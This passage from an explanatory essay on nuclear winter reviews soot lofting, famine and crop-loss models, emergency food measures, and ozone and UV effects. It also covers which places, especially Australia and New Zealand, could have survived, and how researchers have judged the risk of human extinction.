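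Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 rose even further, from 14 to 30 kilometres. The fires put about 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, including roughly 0.02 Tg of black carbon. The 150 Tg scenario would involve more than 6,000 times as much black carbon.

The wildfires therefore show that smoke can loft itself even when only a small share of it is black carbon. They do not show how much of a burning city's soot would get high enough for self-lofting to start. The wildfire smoke first rose on the heat of pyrocumulonimbus clouds, which are thunderclouds that form above intense fires.

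Smoke from firestorms, too, seems to need moisture to reach the stratosphere. In the tropics, a dry plume would have to be about 60 °C hotter than the surrounding air at a height of one kilometre to get there, but simulated firestorms produce less than half that temperature difference. With moisture, their plumes can reach the stratosphere. This undermines the dry Los Alamos simulations, but it also means that the weather on the day would affect how much soot rose, and the clouds that help lift it could also rain some of it out.

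Hiroshima provides the only direct evidence from a nuclear firestorm. A team led by the atmospheric scientist David Romps estimated how high the smoke rose using the flight log of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. The navigator wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when the aircraft was about 750 kilometres away and 7.4 kilometres up (Starr, 2026, *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*).

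According to a military memorandum, the cloud was hidden by haze rather than by the curvature of the Earth, so its top must still have been above the horizon. Romps's team calculated how tall the cloud had to be for this to be true, allowing for the way air bends light. After 100,000 simulations with slightly different positions and weather, they concluded with 95 percent confidence that it had reached at least 11.3 kilometres.

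That height is within the range where Mills and Coupe placed their soot, which supports their assumption. But it is in the upper troposphere, several kilometres below where the stratosphere begins over Hiroshima in summer. Most of a cloud's soot can also be well below its top. In the Los Alamos simulation, the plume from the fireball also rose to about 13 kilometres, but most of the soot stayed below 9.

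The atomic bomb caused a firestorm in Hiroshima, a city of mostly wooden buildings. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki three days later did not cause one, and it burned only about a quarter as much land. Hills shielded part of Nagasaki, and there may have been less fuel. Two attacks are too few to reliably estimate how many modern cities would burn like Hiroshima.

### What the National Academies concluded

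The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the question. Their 2025 report proposes four scenarios for future research:

| Scenario | Warheads exploded |
|---|---|
| Large exchange between major nuclear powers | 2,000 |
| Moderate exchange | 400 |
| War between regional powers | 150 |
| Single explosion | 1 |

The committee found that a country would more likely use about half of its arsenal than all of it. It also noted that many earlier studies had assumed far more high-yield warheads than exist today. The largest scenario has fewer than half of the 4,400 warheads assumed in the simulations with 150 Tg of soot. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, it would fall from 150 Tg to 68 Tg. The reduction could be smaller if both sides still hit the largest cities, or larger if they mostly hit missile silos.

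The report gives no estimate of its own for soot, cooling or deaths. The committee did no quantitative modelling and did not connect its four scenarios to particular outcomes. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step, from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and is especially large for fires, emissions and human behaviour. It recommended that research groups run different models with the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

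In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. The panel's report is due in 2027.

Current evidence suggests that 150 teragrams of soot is near the upper limit for today's arsenals. Reaching that amount would require both sides to burn hundreds of cities and most of the soot to rise into the stratosphere. A full-scale exchange could plausibly put tens of teragrams there, but a few teragrams is also possible, particularly if firestorms are rare in modern cities.

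### Would the arsenals of the 1980s have been worse?

At their peak in 1986, the world's arsenals held 16 times as many warheads as are used in the 150 Tg scenario. A war that used only half of them would have caused eight times as many explosions. The amount of soot would have risen by much less, because further strikes on a city that had already burned would have added little.

The published scenarios already reflect this limit. The full-scale exchange has about 290 times the total yield of the war between India and Pakistan but produces only 30 times as much soot, because the first few warheads burn the densest cities and later ones hit places with less fuel or areas that have already burned. The 1990 reassessment considered a war between the Cold War alliances, and its highest soot figure was 290 Tg, about twice the modern standard.

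Doubling the soot would less than double the cooling. Suppose 150 Tg lets 35 percent of sunlight through. Another 150 Tg would then let through roughly 35 percent of what remained, or about 12 percent of normal. The loss of sunlight would rise only from 65 to 88 percent, so the extra soot would affect temperature less than the first 150 Tg did. The National Academies also expect the effects to level off once the smoke is thick enough.

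But plants depend on the light that remains, which in this example would fall by almost two-thirds. It could therefore keep getting darker after the cooling began to level off. The approximation probably exaggerates this, because denser soot would clump together and fall out faster.

The extra soot would also prolong the winter, though not by much. If the amount of soot falls by 63 percent every 3.5 years, a cloud of 300 Tg takes about 2.4 years to shrink to 150 Tg. After that, the winter would follow roughly the same course as in the 150 Tg case.

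The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs was far more severe. In simulations of its aftermath, tens of thousands of teragrams (Tg) of soot reduce sunlight at the surface to well below 1 percent of normal, too little for photosynthesis in most of the ocean. With 150 Tg, light falls below 5 percent of normal only in parts of the polar regions during the first summer. A war in the 1980s might have caused deeper darkness than that, lasting two or three years longer, but it would have put at most about a hundredth as much soot into the air as the asteroid did.

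## How many people would starve in a nuclear winter?

A nuclear winter would kill mostly through hunger. In the most comprehensive study of such a famine, published in 2022, climate, crop and fishery researchers estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Even in their worst case, more than a billion people would have food.

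### How cold and dim light become lost calories

The team began with simulated weather for six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 teragrams (Tg). They put the temperature, rainfall and sunlight into a model of how maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat grow across the world's farmland.

Cold would cause much of the crop loss, because crops need enough accumulated warmth to ripen. Suppose a crop needs 1,200 degree-days, meaning that each day's degrees above 10 °C must add up to 1,200. At an average of 20 °C, it ripens in 120 days. At 14 °C it needs 300 days, and outside the tropics frost would usually kill it first.

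With 5 Tg of soot, the calories from these four crops fall by an average of 7 percent over the first five years. With 47 Tg the loss reaches about 50 percent, and with 150 Tg it reaches about 90 percent in the third and fourth years.

The team used a separate model to estimate the fish catch from sea temperature and plankton growth. The oceans cool less than the land, so plankton growth falls by only 37 percent in the worst case. But wild sea fish provide about 0.5 percent of the world's calories, so fishing could not replace much grain. For meat, milk and eggs, the team assumed output would fall in proportion to the supply of pasture and feed.

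### Five billion people without food

Estimating how many people would die from lost harvests requires assumptions about how people would behave. The team assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, that international food trade would stop, and that farmers would keep planting the same crops in the same places. In the version below, people eat half the grain that now goes to livestock. Each country provides 1,911 kilocalories per person per day to as many of its people as possible, and everyone else gets nothing.

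The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a wider war that also hits cities in the United States, Russia, China, Europe and Japan. The figures are based on the 2010 population of the countries studied, which was 6.7 billion.

| Soot | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the next year | With food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 6.4 billion |
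| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 5.8 billion |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.4 billion |

The model does not subtract the people killed by the explosions, who number 360 million in the largest war. If all of them would otherwise have had food, about 1 billion people would be left.

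In the smaller wars, the result depends heavily on what is assumed about trade. If trade stopped but harvests stayed normal, countries' own food could support only about 95 percent of people, leaving roughly 350 million without enough. That is more than the 255 million in the first row, where people eat some of the grain now fed to animals. But if people ate all of that grain, wasted no food at home and shared everything equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot.

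With 150 Tg of soot, there would not be enough food for everyone, however it was shared. The food supply would fall by about 99 percent in the United States, Russia and China, and by 65 percent in India. Australia is the main exception, because spring wheat still grows well there in the model.

### Why the famine figures do not predict extinction

The number of people without food measures the food shortage. The team worked out how many people the remaining food could support, assumed those people would survive, and counted everyone else as likely to die.

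Fewer people could survive than the estimated 1.4 billion, which relies on some people eating enough while their neighbours eat nothing. If a country with enough food for a quarter of its people shared it equally, each person would get about 480 kilocalories a day, and nearly everyone would starve. Hungry people might also eat the seed grain and breeding animals needed for the next year's food.

Famine, unlike fallout, eases as people die, because the same harvest feeds a smaller population. It could cause extinction only if food production fell almost to zero everywhere. A group of 5,000 people, enough to give the species a good chance of recovery, needs about 1,000 tonnes of grain a year. At 2 tonnes per hectare, that would take 5 square kilometres of farmland.

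### A food budget at a quarter of normal production

Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, puts the world's food stores at about three-quarters of a year's supply. If harvests fell to 25 percent of normal and the whole world shared its food, these stores could delay the famine by about a year at normal rates of consumption.

| | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|
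| Normal food supply, including waste | 2,855 |
| Supply at 25 percent of normal | 714 |
| Daily need | 2,100 |
| Gap between need and supply | 1,386 |

Food stores hold about 780,000 kilocalories per person, enough to make up for the shortfall in the harvest for about 18 months. After that, the harvest could feed 34 percent of people, or about 2.7 billion of today's 8 billion.

If production stayed at 25 percent for five years, spreading the stored food over that whole period could keep about 54 percent of people alive. More people would survive to the end than if the stores were used up sooner, but governments would have to let nearly half the population starve while the warehouses were still full. This estimate also assumes that no food spoils and that the war does not come just before a harvest, when stores are lowest.

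### Could emergency measures prevent the famine?

The 2022 team left most kinds of adaptation for later research. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) starts from the harvest losses for 150 Tg of soot and calculates the best use of the remaining food, month by month for ten years. The table shows the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month. Each row adds a measure to those above it.

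| Measures | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste, and less grain for animals and biofuel | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stored food | 37% | – |
| Strict priority for people over animals and biofuel | 51% | 69% |
| Emergency foods | 68% | 109% |

In the model without trade, ordinary measures such as rationing and eating animal feed add 36 percentage points, while emergency foods made with new technology add 17. With trade, everyone has enough food if emergency foods are available, but famine is widespread without them.

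The emergency foods include seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar made from plant fibre in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Production of all of them would have to expand very quickly. Seaweed farms would need to grow by 2,100 square kilometres a day, using about 300 times as much synthetic rope as the world made in 2016. The plan also includes 190 million hectares of greenhouses, an area more than half the size of India. *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that the bacteria could meet the world's protein needs only after 2.5 to 4.5 years, and the stored food would run out long before then.

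Rivers and colleagues call their analysis a best case and treat the percentages as upper limits on survival, because their model leaves out fighting, hoarding, migration and economic collapse. Most of the researchers work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a group that promotes preparing these foods in advance, with research and pilot plants costing $30 million to $300 million.

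Moving crops requires less new industry. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) simulated six major crops and found that without adaptation, calorie production in the worst year would fall by 23 percent with 16 Tg of soot, 53 percent with 47 Tg and 85 percent with 150 Tg. After mild cooling, farmers would do best to plant more rice and maize where it was still warm enough. With 150 Tg, they would have to switch to hardier crops such as rapeseed, which could raise production from 15 to about 30 percent of normal. That could save billions of people but would not prevent a famine.

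Farmers would also need the right seed within months. Yuning Shi and colleagues, in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (2025), found that planting faster-ripening types of maize would raise production by about 10 percent over the recovery period, but warned that there might not be enough seed. They proposed storing kits of seed and instructions for each region in advance.

### What could make the famine worse

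The 2022 famine estimate includes the effects of lost sunlight, warmth and rain, but not of shortages of fuel, fertiliser or working machinery. According to Jehn, losing fertiliser, pesticides and other industrial supplies could reduce production by up to 70 percent, which would partly add to the losses from cold. If a harvest already down to a quarter of normal fell by the full 70 percent, 7.5 percent of normal production would remain, enough to feed about 800 million people. The combined loss would probably be smaller, because crops stunted by cold benefit less from fertiliser.

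The damage would also be smaller in regions that depend less on fertiliser and pesticides, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. In *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) calculate that with 150 Tg of soot and no fertiliser or machines, people could use draught animals to work existing and new fields and feed over half the world by the fourth year. Many people would starve before then, and some would probably eat the draught animals.

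Food trade would probably shrink just when countries needed it most. About two-thirds of countries import more food than they export, according to *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice after a war that produced 37 Tg of soot. In the model, most countries lost 50 to 100 percent of their imports, because the main exporters are in regions where the cold does the most damage. Governments might cut off the remaining trade by banning food exports, as several did during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Those events all reduced the world's food supply far less than a nuclear winter would.

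Water is another problem. Jehn cites a 2026 study that found the ground would freeze deeply enough to disrupt drinking water supplies across much of the northern hemisphere. People could melt snow, but a city without running water would be hard to live in, and many survivors might have to leave.

All these estimates depend on crop models that nobody had checked against plants grown in such dim light. Blouin, Abrams and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind (*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, 2026), growing wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers that imitated an extreme nuclear winter. At tropical temperatures of 18 to 20 °C, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60 percent of the present world average. Canola and potatoes also did well, though the researchers had only one pot of each.

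In the chamber that imitated a temperate climate, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. Crop models do not include such collapses, so they may overestimate harvests in temperate countries. The researchers still recovered 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would collect much less from flattened plants. That loss would be disastrous for countries that rely on machines to feed large cities, but it matters less for extinction because a few thousand people could harvest their grain by hand. The wheat results come from a handful of pots, and a growth chamber has no storms, pests or sudden frosts.

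### Ozone loss and ultraviolet light

As the soot cleared, survivors would face stronger ultraviolet light, because the hot soot would have destroyed much of the ozone layer. Nitrogen oxides from the nuclear fireballs would have destroyed a little more. The main danger is UV-B, which causes most sunburn and can damage DNA.

In simulations from 2021, a war that produces 5 Tg of soot destroys about 25 percent of the world's ozone, and one that produces 150 Tg destroys about 75 percent. *Nuclear War In a World Brimming With Plastic* (Yook and Solomon, 2025) suggests that the smaller war could destroy about 40 percent when simulations include the chlorine and bromine that burning buildings and plastics would release.

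Soot blocks ultraviolet light, so more soot does not always mean more ultraviolet at the surface. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* that surface UV-B falls by about 90 percent within six months in the 150 Tg case. By the eighth or ninth year, most of the soot has gone but the ozone has not recovered, and UV-B is about 40 percent above normal. The UV index exceeds 35 in the tropics during some of those years, and the World Health Organization classes anything above 11 as extreme.

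Xu and colleagues combined these simulations with data on how skin cancer rises with exposure. They used the world's population in 2000 and assumed that people would spend as much time outdoors as before.

| Soot | Change in skin cancer deaths in the first 10 to 15 years | Change over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 5,300 to 9,800 more | 21,200 to 75,000 more |
| 150 Tg | 8,500 fewer | 15,800 fewer |

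Skin cancer killed about 72,000 people in 2000, so even the highest figure would add only about as many deaths over a century as skin cancer caused in that one year. The estimate does not cover eye damage, and hungry people with weakened immune systems might be more vulnerable. But clothing, hats and shade would protect survivors from most of the danger.

Crops have no such protection. Shi and colleagues simulated maize at 38,572 locations and found that annual production could fall by 7 percent with 5 Tg of soot and by 80 percent with 150 Tg. UV-B could reduce it by a further 7 percent. Mulhollem's *Simulating the unthinkable* adds the two losses to give a worst case of 87 percent. But UV-B damage peaks six to eight years after the war, when the worst of the cold has passed, so the two losses would probably not peak in the same year. Stronger ultraviolet would slow the recovery of farming,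 and its effects on wild plants and animals are largely unknown.

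## Where would people have survived a nuclear war?

After a full-scale nuclear war, the safest places would probably have been in the Southern Hemisphere, especially Australia and New Zealand. Both countries produce far more food than their people eat, and in models they could feed everyone even with 150 teragrams (Tg) of soot in the stratosphere. But they import most of their medicines, machinery and fuel, and Australia would probably have been a target.

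### Why the south would fare better

The Southern Hemisphere's most obvious advantage in a nuclear war is that it has few targets. No country there has nuclear weapons, as Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) note in *No Place to Hide*, a review of where people could best withstand global catastrophes. South Africa built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s but later dismantled them.

Air near the ground also crosses the equator slowly. Winds from the two hemispheres meet in a belt of storms near the equator, where the air rises and mostly flows back the way it came. The lower air of the two hemispheres takes about a year to mix, but rain washes smoke and dust out of it within weeks.

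This is why fallout would do little harm in the far south. In *Nuclear War*, Green (2022) revisits the government-funded inquiry he led in 1986 and 1987 into how a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere would affect New Zealand. Experts told the inquiry that fallout would give each New Zealander about 20 millisieverts over 50 years, a fifth of the normal background dose for that period.

The third advantage is that oceans cover about four-fifths of the Southern Hemisphere, compared with three-fifths of the Northern. Water loses heat slowly, so islands and coasts cool less than the middle of a large continent.

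Soot in the stratosphere weakens this protection because it lasts long enough to spread south, as it does in the 150 Tg simulation. Both hemispheres cool, and temperatures are lowest two to three years after the war, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. But the south cools less. Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, put New Zealand's cooling at up to 5 °C, while summers in North America and Eurasia would be at least 20 °C colder.

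### Which islands could feed themselves?

In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, Boyd and Wilson looked for island nations that could get through a nuclear winter with their societies intact. They reduced each country's 2013 food production by the percentage losses from the 2022 famine study and ruled out any country left with less than 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight.

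Only five of 38 island nations passed with 150 Tg of soot: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. Three more passed with 5 Tg. The figures below are in kilocalories per person per day and come from an early version of the study. Some of them changed slightly in the published version.

| Country | Normal | 5 Tg | 27 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,900 | 13,000 | 11,500 | 9,500 |
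| New Zealand | 9,600 | 9,300 | 7,800 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,700 | 10,100 | 6,900 | 3,500 |
| Vanuatu | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,200 | 3,100 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,400 | 3,300 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Mauritius | 2,400 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 1,900 |
| Indonesia | 4,700 | 4,600 | 4,200 | 1,900 |
| Philippines | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,200 | 1,000 |

Australia would have by far the largest food surplus. In the case with 150 Tg of soot, it could feed 85 million people besides its own population, and New Zealand could feed about 4 million more. A country that couldn't feed its whole population could still have many survivors. Indonesia and the Philippines would together produce enough food for about 280 million people, if those people ate properly and everyone else there got nothing.

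The results for the smaller islands are less reliable. The famine study modelled only four crops and sea fish, but people in Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands eat a lot of yams, taro and sweet potatoes, which grow poorly in the cold. Iceland grows hardly any of the four modelled crops, so its score probably depends mostly on fish. Iceland also belongs to NATO and has an air base that the alliance uses, so it could well be a target.

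Boyd and Wilson also ranked the eight countries on 13 factors that might help a society keep functioning, including food, energy, manufacturing, political stability and military spending. Australia had the best average rank, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The average is crude because it gives the share of people who use the internet as much weight as the food supply.

Jehn and colleagues also rank Australia first as a refuge from catastrophes that block sunlight, and suggest that Tasmania could be a refuge within Australia. They consider Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand the next best. Their review isn't fully independent support, since Boyd co-wrote it and it draws on his earlier work.

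### Food, fuel and medicine in New Zealand

New Zealand's large food surplus is mainly dairy products. The milk powder it now exports could supply about 90 percent of the calories its people need, even in the 150 Tg case. But making milk powder requires trucks or trains to collect milk daily and large factories to process it, and these might not keep running without imported fuel and parts.

Wilson and colleagues therefore calculated which mix of frost-resistant crops would provide enough energy and protein for New Zealanders from the least land. This mix was almost all wheat, with carrots on about 3 percent of the area. In a normal climate, it would take 116,000 hectares, or 19 percent of the country's cropland. If yields fell by 61 percent, as in the 150 Tg case, it would take 48 percent.

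New Zealand's current frost-resistant crops could supply 74 percent of the population's food energy needs in a normal climate, but only 29 percent if crop output fell by 61 percent. Farmers would need time and seed to plant more, and grain might not ripen at all in the far south. Livestock could fill part of the gap, because the main pasture grasses also survive frost.

Fuel is a more immediate problem. New Zealand's only oil refinery closed in 2022, and that year the government announced that companies would have to keep just 21 days' supply of diesel in the country. Trucks deliver most of the food, and nearly all of them run on diesel.

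Growing food takes little diesel, though. New Zealand's farmers could grow enough wheat for the whole country with as little as 5.4 million litres a year in a normal climate, and the country normally burns roughly 10 million litres a day. Canola grown on a few percent of the land now used for grain could replace the diesel farmers need, if someone built the facilities to process it. The government would have to reserve fuel for farms almost immediately, before everyone else used it up.

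Medicines would be harder to replace. *Capacity to manufacture key pharmaceuticals in New Zealand after a global catastrophe* (Wilson, Wood and Boyd, 2025) examined ten widely prescribed drugs, including the antibiotic amoxicillin and the asthma drug salbutamol, and concluded that New Zealand could make none of them by modern methods without trade. People could make some aspirin from willow bark, but less efficiently. The 1987 inquiry estimated that a lack of insulin alone would kill more than 6,000 people with severe diabetes in the first year, five times as many as would eventually die of cancer from fallout.

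Few New Zealanders recognized that losing trade would be the most serious consequence of a nuclear war. In a survey for the inquiry, only 4 percent named it, while 46 percent named fallout. The inquiry estimated that losing northern markets could put 40 to 50 percent of workers out of a job. *Future Contingencies 4 Nuclear Disaster* (1982), an earlier official report by the Commission for the Future, had also concluded that losing trading partners would do the most harm.

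Whether people would cooperate is much harder to predict. Green's team ran role-playing exercises in which one group acted as the Cabinet and another as ordinary citizens. After up to two hours of discussion, the Cabinet announced harsh emergency measures, and the outraged citizens rejected them. The inquiry urged the government to prepare, but Green later told the NZ Herald that nothing had happened.

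Boyd and Wilson think New Zealand might fall back to eighteenth-century farming as fuel ran out and machines broke down. Many people could die in such a collapse. But eighteenth-century farming fed hundreds of millions of people worldwide, so losing modern industry would not by itself threaten the species.

### Would Australia and New Zealand have been spared?

Australia probably would have been attacked. Military experts advised the New Zealand inquiry on likely targets, and in its mildest scenario nuclear weapons destroyed three communication facilities that Australia shared with the United States. *Nuclear War Impacts on Distant, Non-Combatant Countries* (Green, 2024) reports that the inquiry also assumed strikes on some Australian military bases. One likely target today is Pine Gap, an intelligence station in the central desert, far from any large city.

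An attack on a port could kill many more people. The United States and Britain plan to start rotating submarines in 2027 through a naval base near Perth, a city of more than 2 million.

New Zealand was a less likely target, at least after it began refusing entry to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships in the mid-1980s. American nuclear-powered warships had visited its ports before then. The Australian climate scientist Barrie Pittock advised both countries to stay out of nuclear alliances because "complicity invites nuclear attack", according to the newspaper report *Planning started by cabinet* (1987).

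The inquiry's likely worst case was 3 megatons exploded on Australia. Fallout from this attack could cause about 650 fatal thyroid cancers among New Zealand's present population, mostly through contaminated milk. People could prevent most of these cancers by limiting their dairy to milk powder and cheese made before the war until the radioactive iodine decayed, which would take two or three months.

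A much heavier attack would still leave many survivors. Australia's five largest cities have about 17 million people. If everyone in them died, roughly 10 million Australians would be left, in a country that normally produces enough food for well over 100 million.

The inquiry also considered a nuclear explosion 400 kilometres above eastern Australia. It would hurt nobody directly, but it would release an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys electronics and overloads power lines. Engineers estimated that New Zealand could restore about a quarter of its electricity network within ten days but only 40 to 50 percent after a year. The inquiry judged such an attack unlikely.

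Refugees would be another strain, particularly for Australia, which people could reach by boat from South-East Asia. New Zealand is much more remote, separated from Tasmania by about 1,500 kilometres of rough sea. New arrivals could bring disease, and fighting over food could destroy crops and livestock. But refugees who reached safety would add to the number of survivors, and Australia might have food for tens of millions of them.

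### Farmers, fishers and herders

People who already produce their own food would lose less when trade stopped. Hundreds of millions of people in the tropics live on small farms, many of which use little fertiliser or machinery. Ladish writes in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* that equatorial regions would cool by about 5 °C in the 150 Tg case, and that some farming would remain possible there. Drought might be the greatest danger in much of the tropics, since the Asian monsoon would fail for years. Farms high in the mountains could also become too cold.

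Fishing communities would have another source of food. Sea fish provide only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories, but that is enough for 40 million people. If catches fell to 1 percent of the present level because fish were scarcer and most boats had no fuel, the remaining catch could still feed 400,000.

Herders can move and take their animals with them as food. But cold and deep snow would probably kill most herds in Mongolia and the Arctic within a year or two, since a single bad winter in Mongolia can already kill millions of animals. Herders in southern Africa and South America would have better chances.

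Small isolated groups can last a very long time. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and Aboriginal Tasmanians lived there without outside contact until Europeans came. Most estimates put their population at several thousand, close to the 5,000 that would give survivors a good chance of recovery. Easter Island is a weaker example. Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* cites it as a place where people survived alone for thousands of years, but most archaeologists now think people settled it less than a thousand years before Europeans arrived.

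### Submarines, bunkers and polar stations

Military and scientific outposts provide much better protection at first, but their supplies run out. The numbers in the table are approximate.

| Refuge | People | How long supplies last | Could they have children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear missile submarine | 150 | About three months | Not in the Cold War, when most navies allowed only men |
| All civil defence shelters in Switzerland, most of them private | 9 million places | Days to weeks | Yes |
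| All Antarctic stations in winter | 1,000 | Often a year or more | Yes, but most staff are men |

A submarine's reactor can run for years and provide fresh water and air, so food limits how long the crew can stay at sea. The crew could wait until the worst local fallout had decayed and then land in the south. But a crew of 130 men and 20 women would have an effective population size of only about 70, so they would need to join other survivors.

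Bunkers protect people against blast and fallout, which are most dangerous in the first weeks, but they don't help much against a decade of cold unless the occupants have enough food. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) argues that the best refuge would not depend on the Earth's surface, and discusses how people underground could grow food and deal with waste. A small group could also live on stored food. For ten years, 500 people would need about 1,000 tonnes of grain, which would fill roughly half an Olympic swimming pool, and few bunkers, if any, hold that much.

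Antarctic stations are far from any target, but nobody can farm there. Staff at coastal stations could hunt seals and penguins for a while, but then they would have to sail to South America, New Zealand or Australia. Their survival would therefore depend on the same southern lands as everyone else's.

### New Zealand after severe losses

Suppose that New Zealand lost all its trade and got the harvests predicted for 150 Tg of soot. To make the case harsher, suppose also that people could eat only the frost-resistant crops they already grow. The table then adds the largest estimated loss from lacking fertiliser, pesticides and other industrial supplies, followed by disease and violence that kill nine in ten of the remaining people.

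| Stage | People alive |
|---|---|
| Before the war | 5.2 million |
| Frost-resistant crops supply 29% of the food needed | 1.5 million |
| Lack of industrial supplies cuts the harvest by another 70% | 460,000 |
| Disease and violence kill 90% of the survivors | 46,000 |

Even then, the country would have about nine times the 5,000 people that would give the species a good chance of recovery. The population would fall to 5,000 only if 99.9 percent of people died, and to 500 only if 99.99 percent did. This example doesn't count food from New Zealand's sheep, cows and fish, or survivors in other countries.

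The survivors could still die out if they ate their seed grain or scattered into groups too small to last. But about 100,000 Māori lived in New Zealand in 1769 without metal tools, farm animals or trade with the outside world. Forty-six thousand survivors would have many more crops to choose from, as well as sheep, cattle and steel tools, though they would first have to get through several cold years.

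A war in the 1980s might have produced twice as much soot, and the harvest estimates don't cover that case. New Zealand was better prepared then in some ways, with only 3.2 million people, a working refinery and a plant that made petrol from natural gas. Its farms now produce more than four times as much food as its people need. If production fell to 1 percent of normal, they could still feed about 220,000 people.

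## How likely do researchers think nuclear extinction was?

Few researchers have put a number on the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone, and nearly all of those who have consider it unlikely. Their figures imply odds ranging from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 if a large war happened. Even the scientists who warned of extinction in the 1980s mostly claimed only that nobody could rule it out.

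### Who said it was possible, and why

Edward Teller wrote in 1947, two years after the first atomic bombs, that one could imagine an atomic war that "will endanger the survival of man". In 1983, Andrei Sakharov gave "a certain degree of probability" to the destruction of the species. Sagan (1983) quotes both in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*.

In 1984, the physicist and peace activist Brian Martin described how the supposed cause of extinction had changed from global fallout in the 1950s to ozone loss in the 1970s and then to nuclear winter.

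The journalist Jonathan Schell made the best-known case that ozone loss could cause extinction. He feared that nitrogen oxides from nuclear fireballs would destroy so much ozone that the extra ultraviolet light would blind animals worldwide, kill crops and wipe out ocean species at the base of the food chain. He accepted that extinction was not certain, but argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that people should treat the possibility as a certainty, because the stake was infinite and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". That argument concerns how to act, and it would apply equally to odds of one in ten or one in a billion.

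In April 1983, 40 biologists met to consider how a nuclear winter, as described by the first calculations, would affect living things. In the resulting paper, *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, Ehrlich and colleagues (1983) concluded that the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that extinction "cannot be excluded". They expected cold, darkness, radiation and ultraviolet light to do more harm together than separately.

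Sagan, who co-wrote the paper, said that the death of every person "now seems possible". He pointed out that effects that earlier studies had overlooked almost always made the expected consequences worse.

Modern simulations don't support the biologists' comparison of the damage with the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. In Sagan's most severe case, a war of 10,000 Mt reduced average daylight in the northern hemisphere to about 0.1 percent of normal, too little for plants to grow. In the modern simulations with 150 Tg of soot, at least 300 times as much light reaches the ground.

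### Martin's critique

Before the nuclear winter papers appeared, Martin (1982), in *Critique of nuclear extinction*, looked for scientific arguments that a nuclear war could kill everyone and found only two of any substance. One was that strontium-90 would cause fatal genetic defects, which almost no scientists accepted. The other, by the physicist Bernard Feld, was that enough fission would give everyone a lethal dose of radiation. But this would have taken at least ten times the weapons that existed, and many people would still have survived in places where less fallout landed.

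Martin also argued against the popular idea of "overkill", the claim that the superpowers could kill everyone several times over. He objected that the calculation behind it assumes deaths rise in proportion to explosive power. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 130,000 people with 13 kilotons, or ten people per ton. At that rate, 6,500 megatons would kill 65 billion people, more than 12 times the world's population at the time. But a bomb a thousand times as powerful would not have killed 130 million people in Hiroshima, because only about 250,000 lived there.

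Martin (1983) replied to Schell separately in *The fate of extinction arguments*. He noted that the superpowers were replacing their largest warheads with smaller ones, which put little nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere. In addition, sunlight at the equator passes through only about half as much ozone as at middle latitudes, and blindness is not known to be more common there.

Martin's estimate of the death toll now looks too low. He expected a major war to kill 400 to 450 million people directly and perhaps several hundred million more through hunger and disease, leaving about 4 billion alive. In 1984 he still thought nuclear winter would have little effect on India. The climate scientist Barrie Pittock replied in *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (1984) that smoke would reach the tropics within weeks and that its effects could last for years. Later models support both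 claims and imply a famine that could kill billions.

Martin's main objection still stands, though, because the warnings never included a convincing account of how the last few thousand people would die.

### Odds if a war happened

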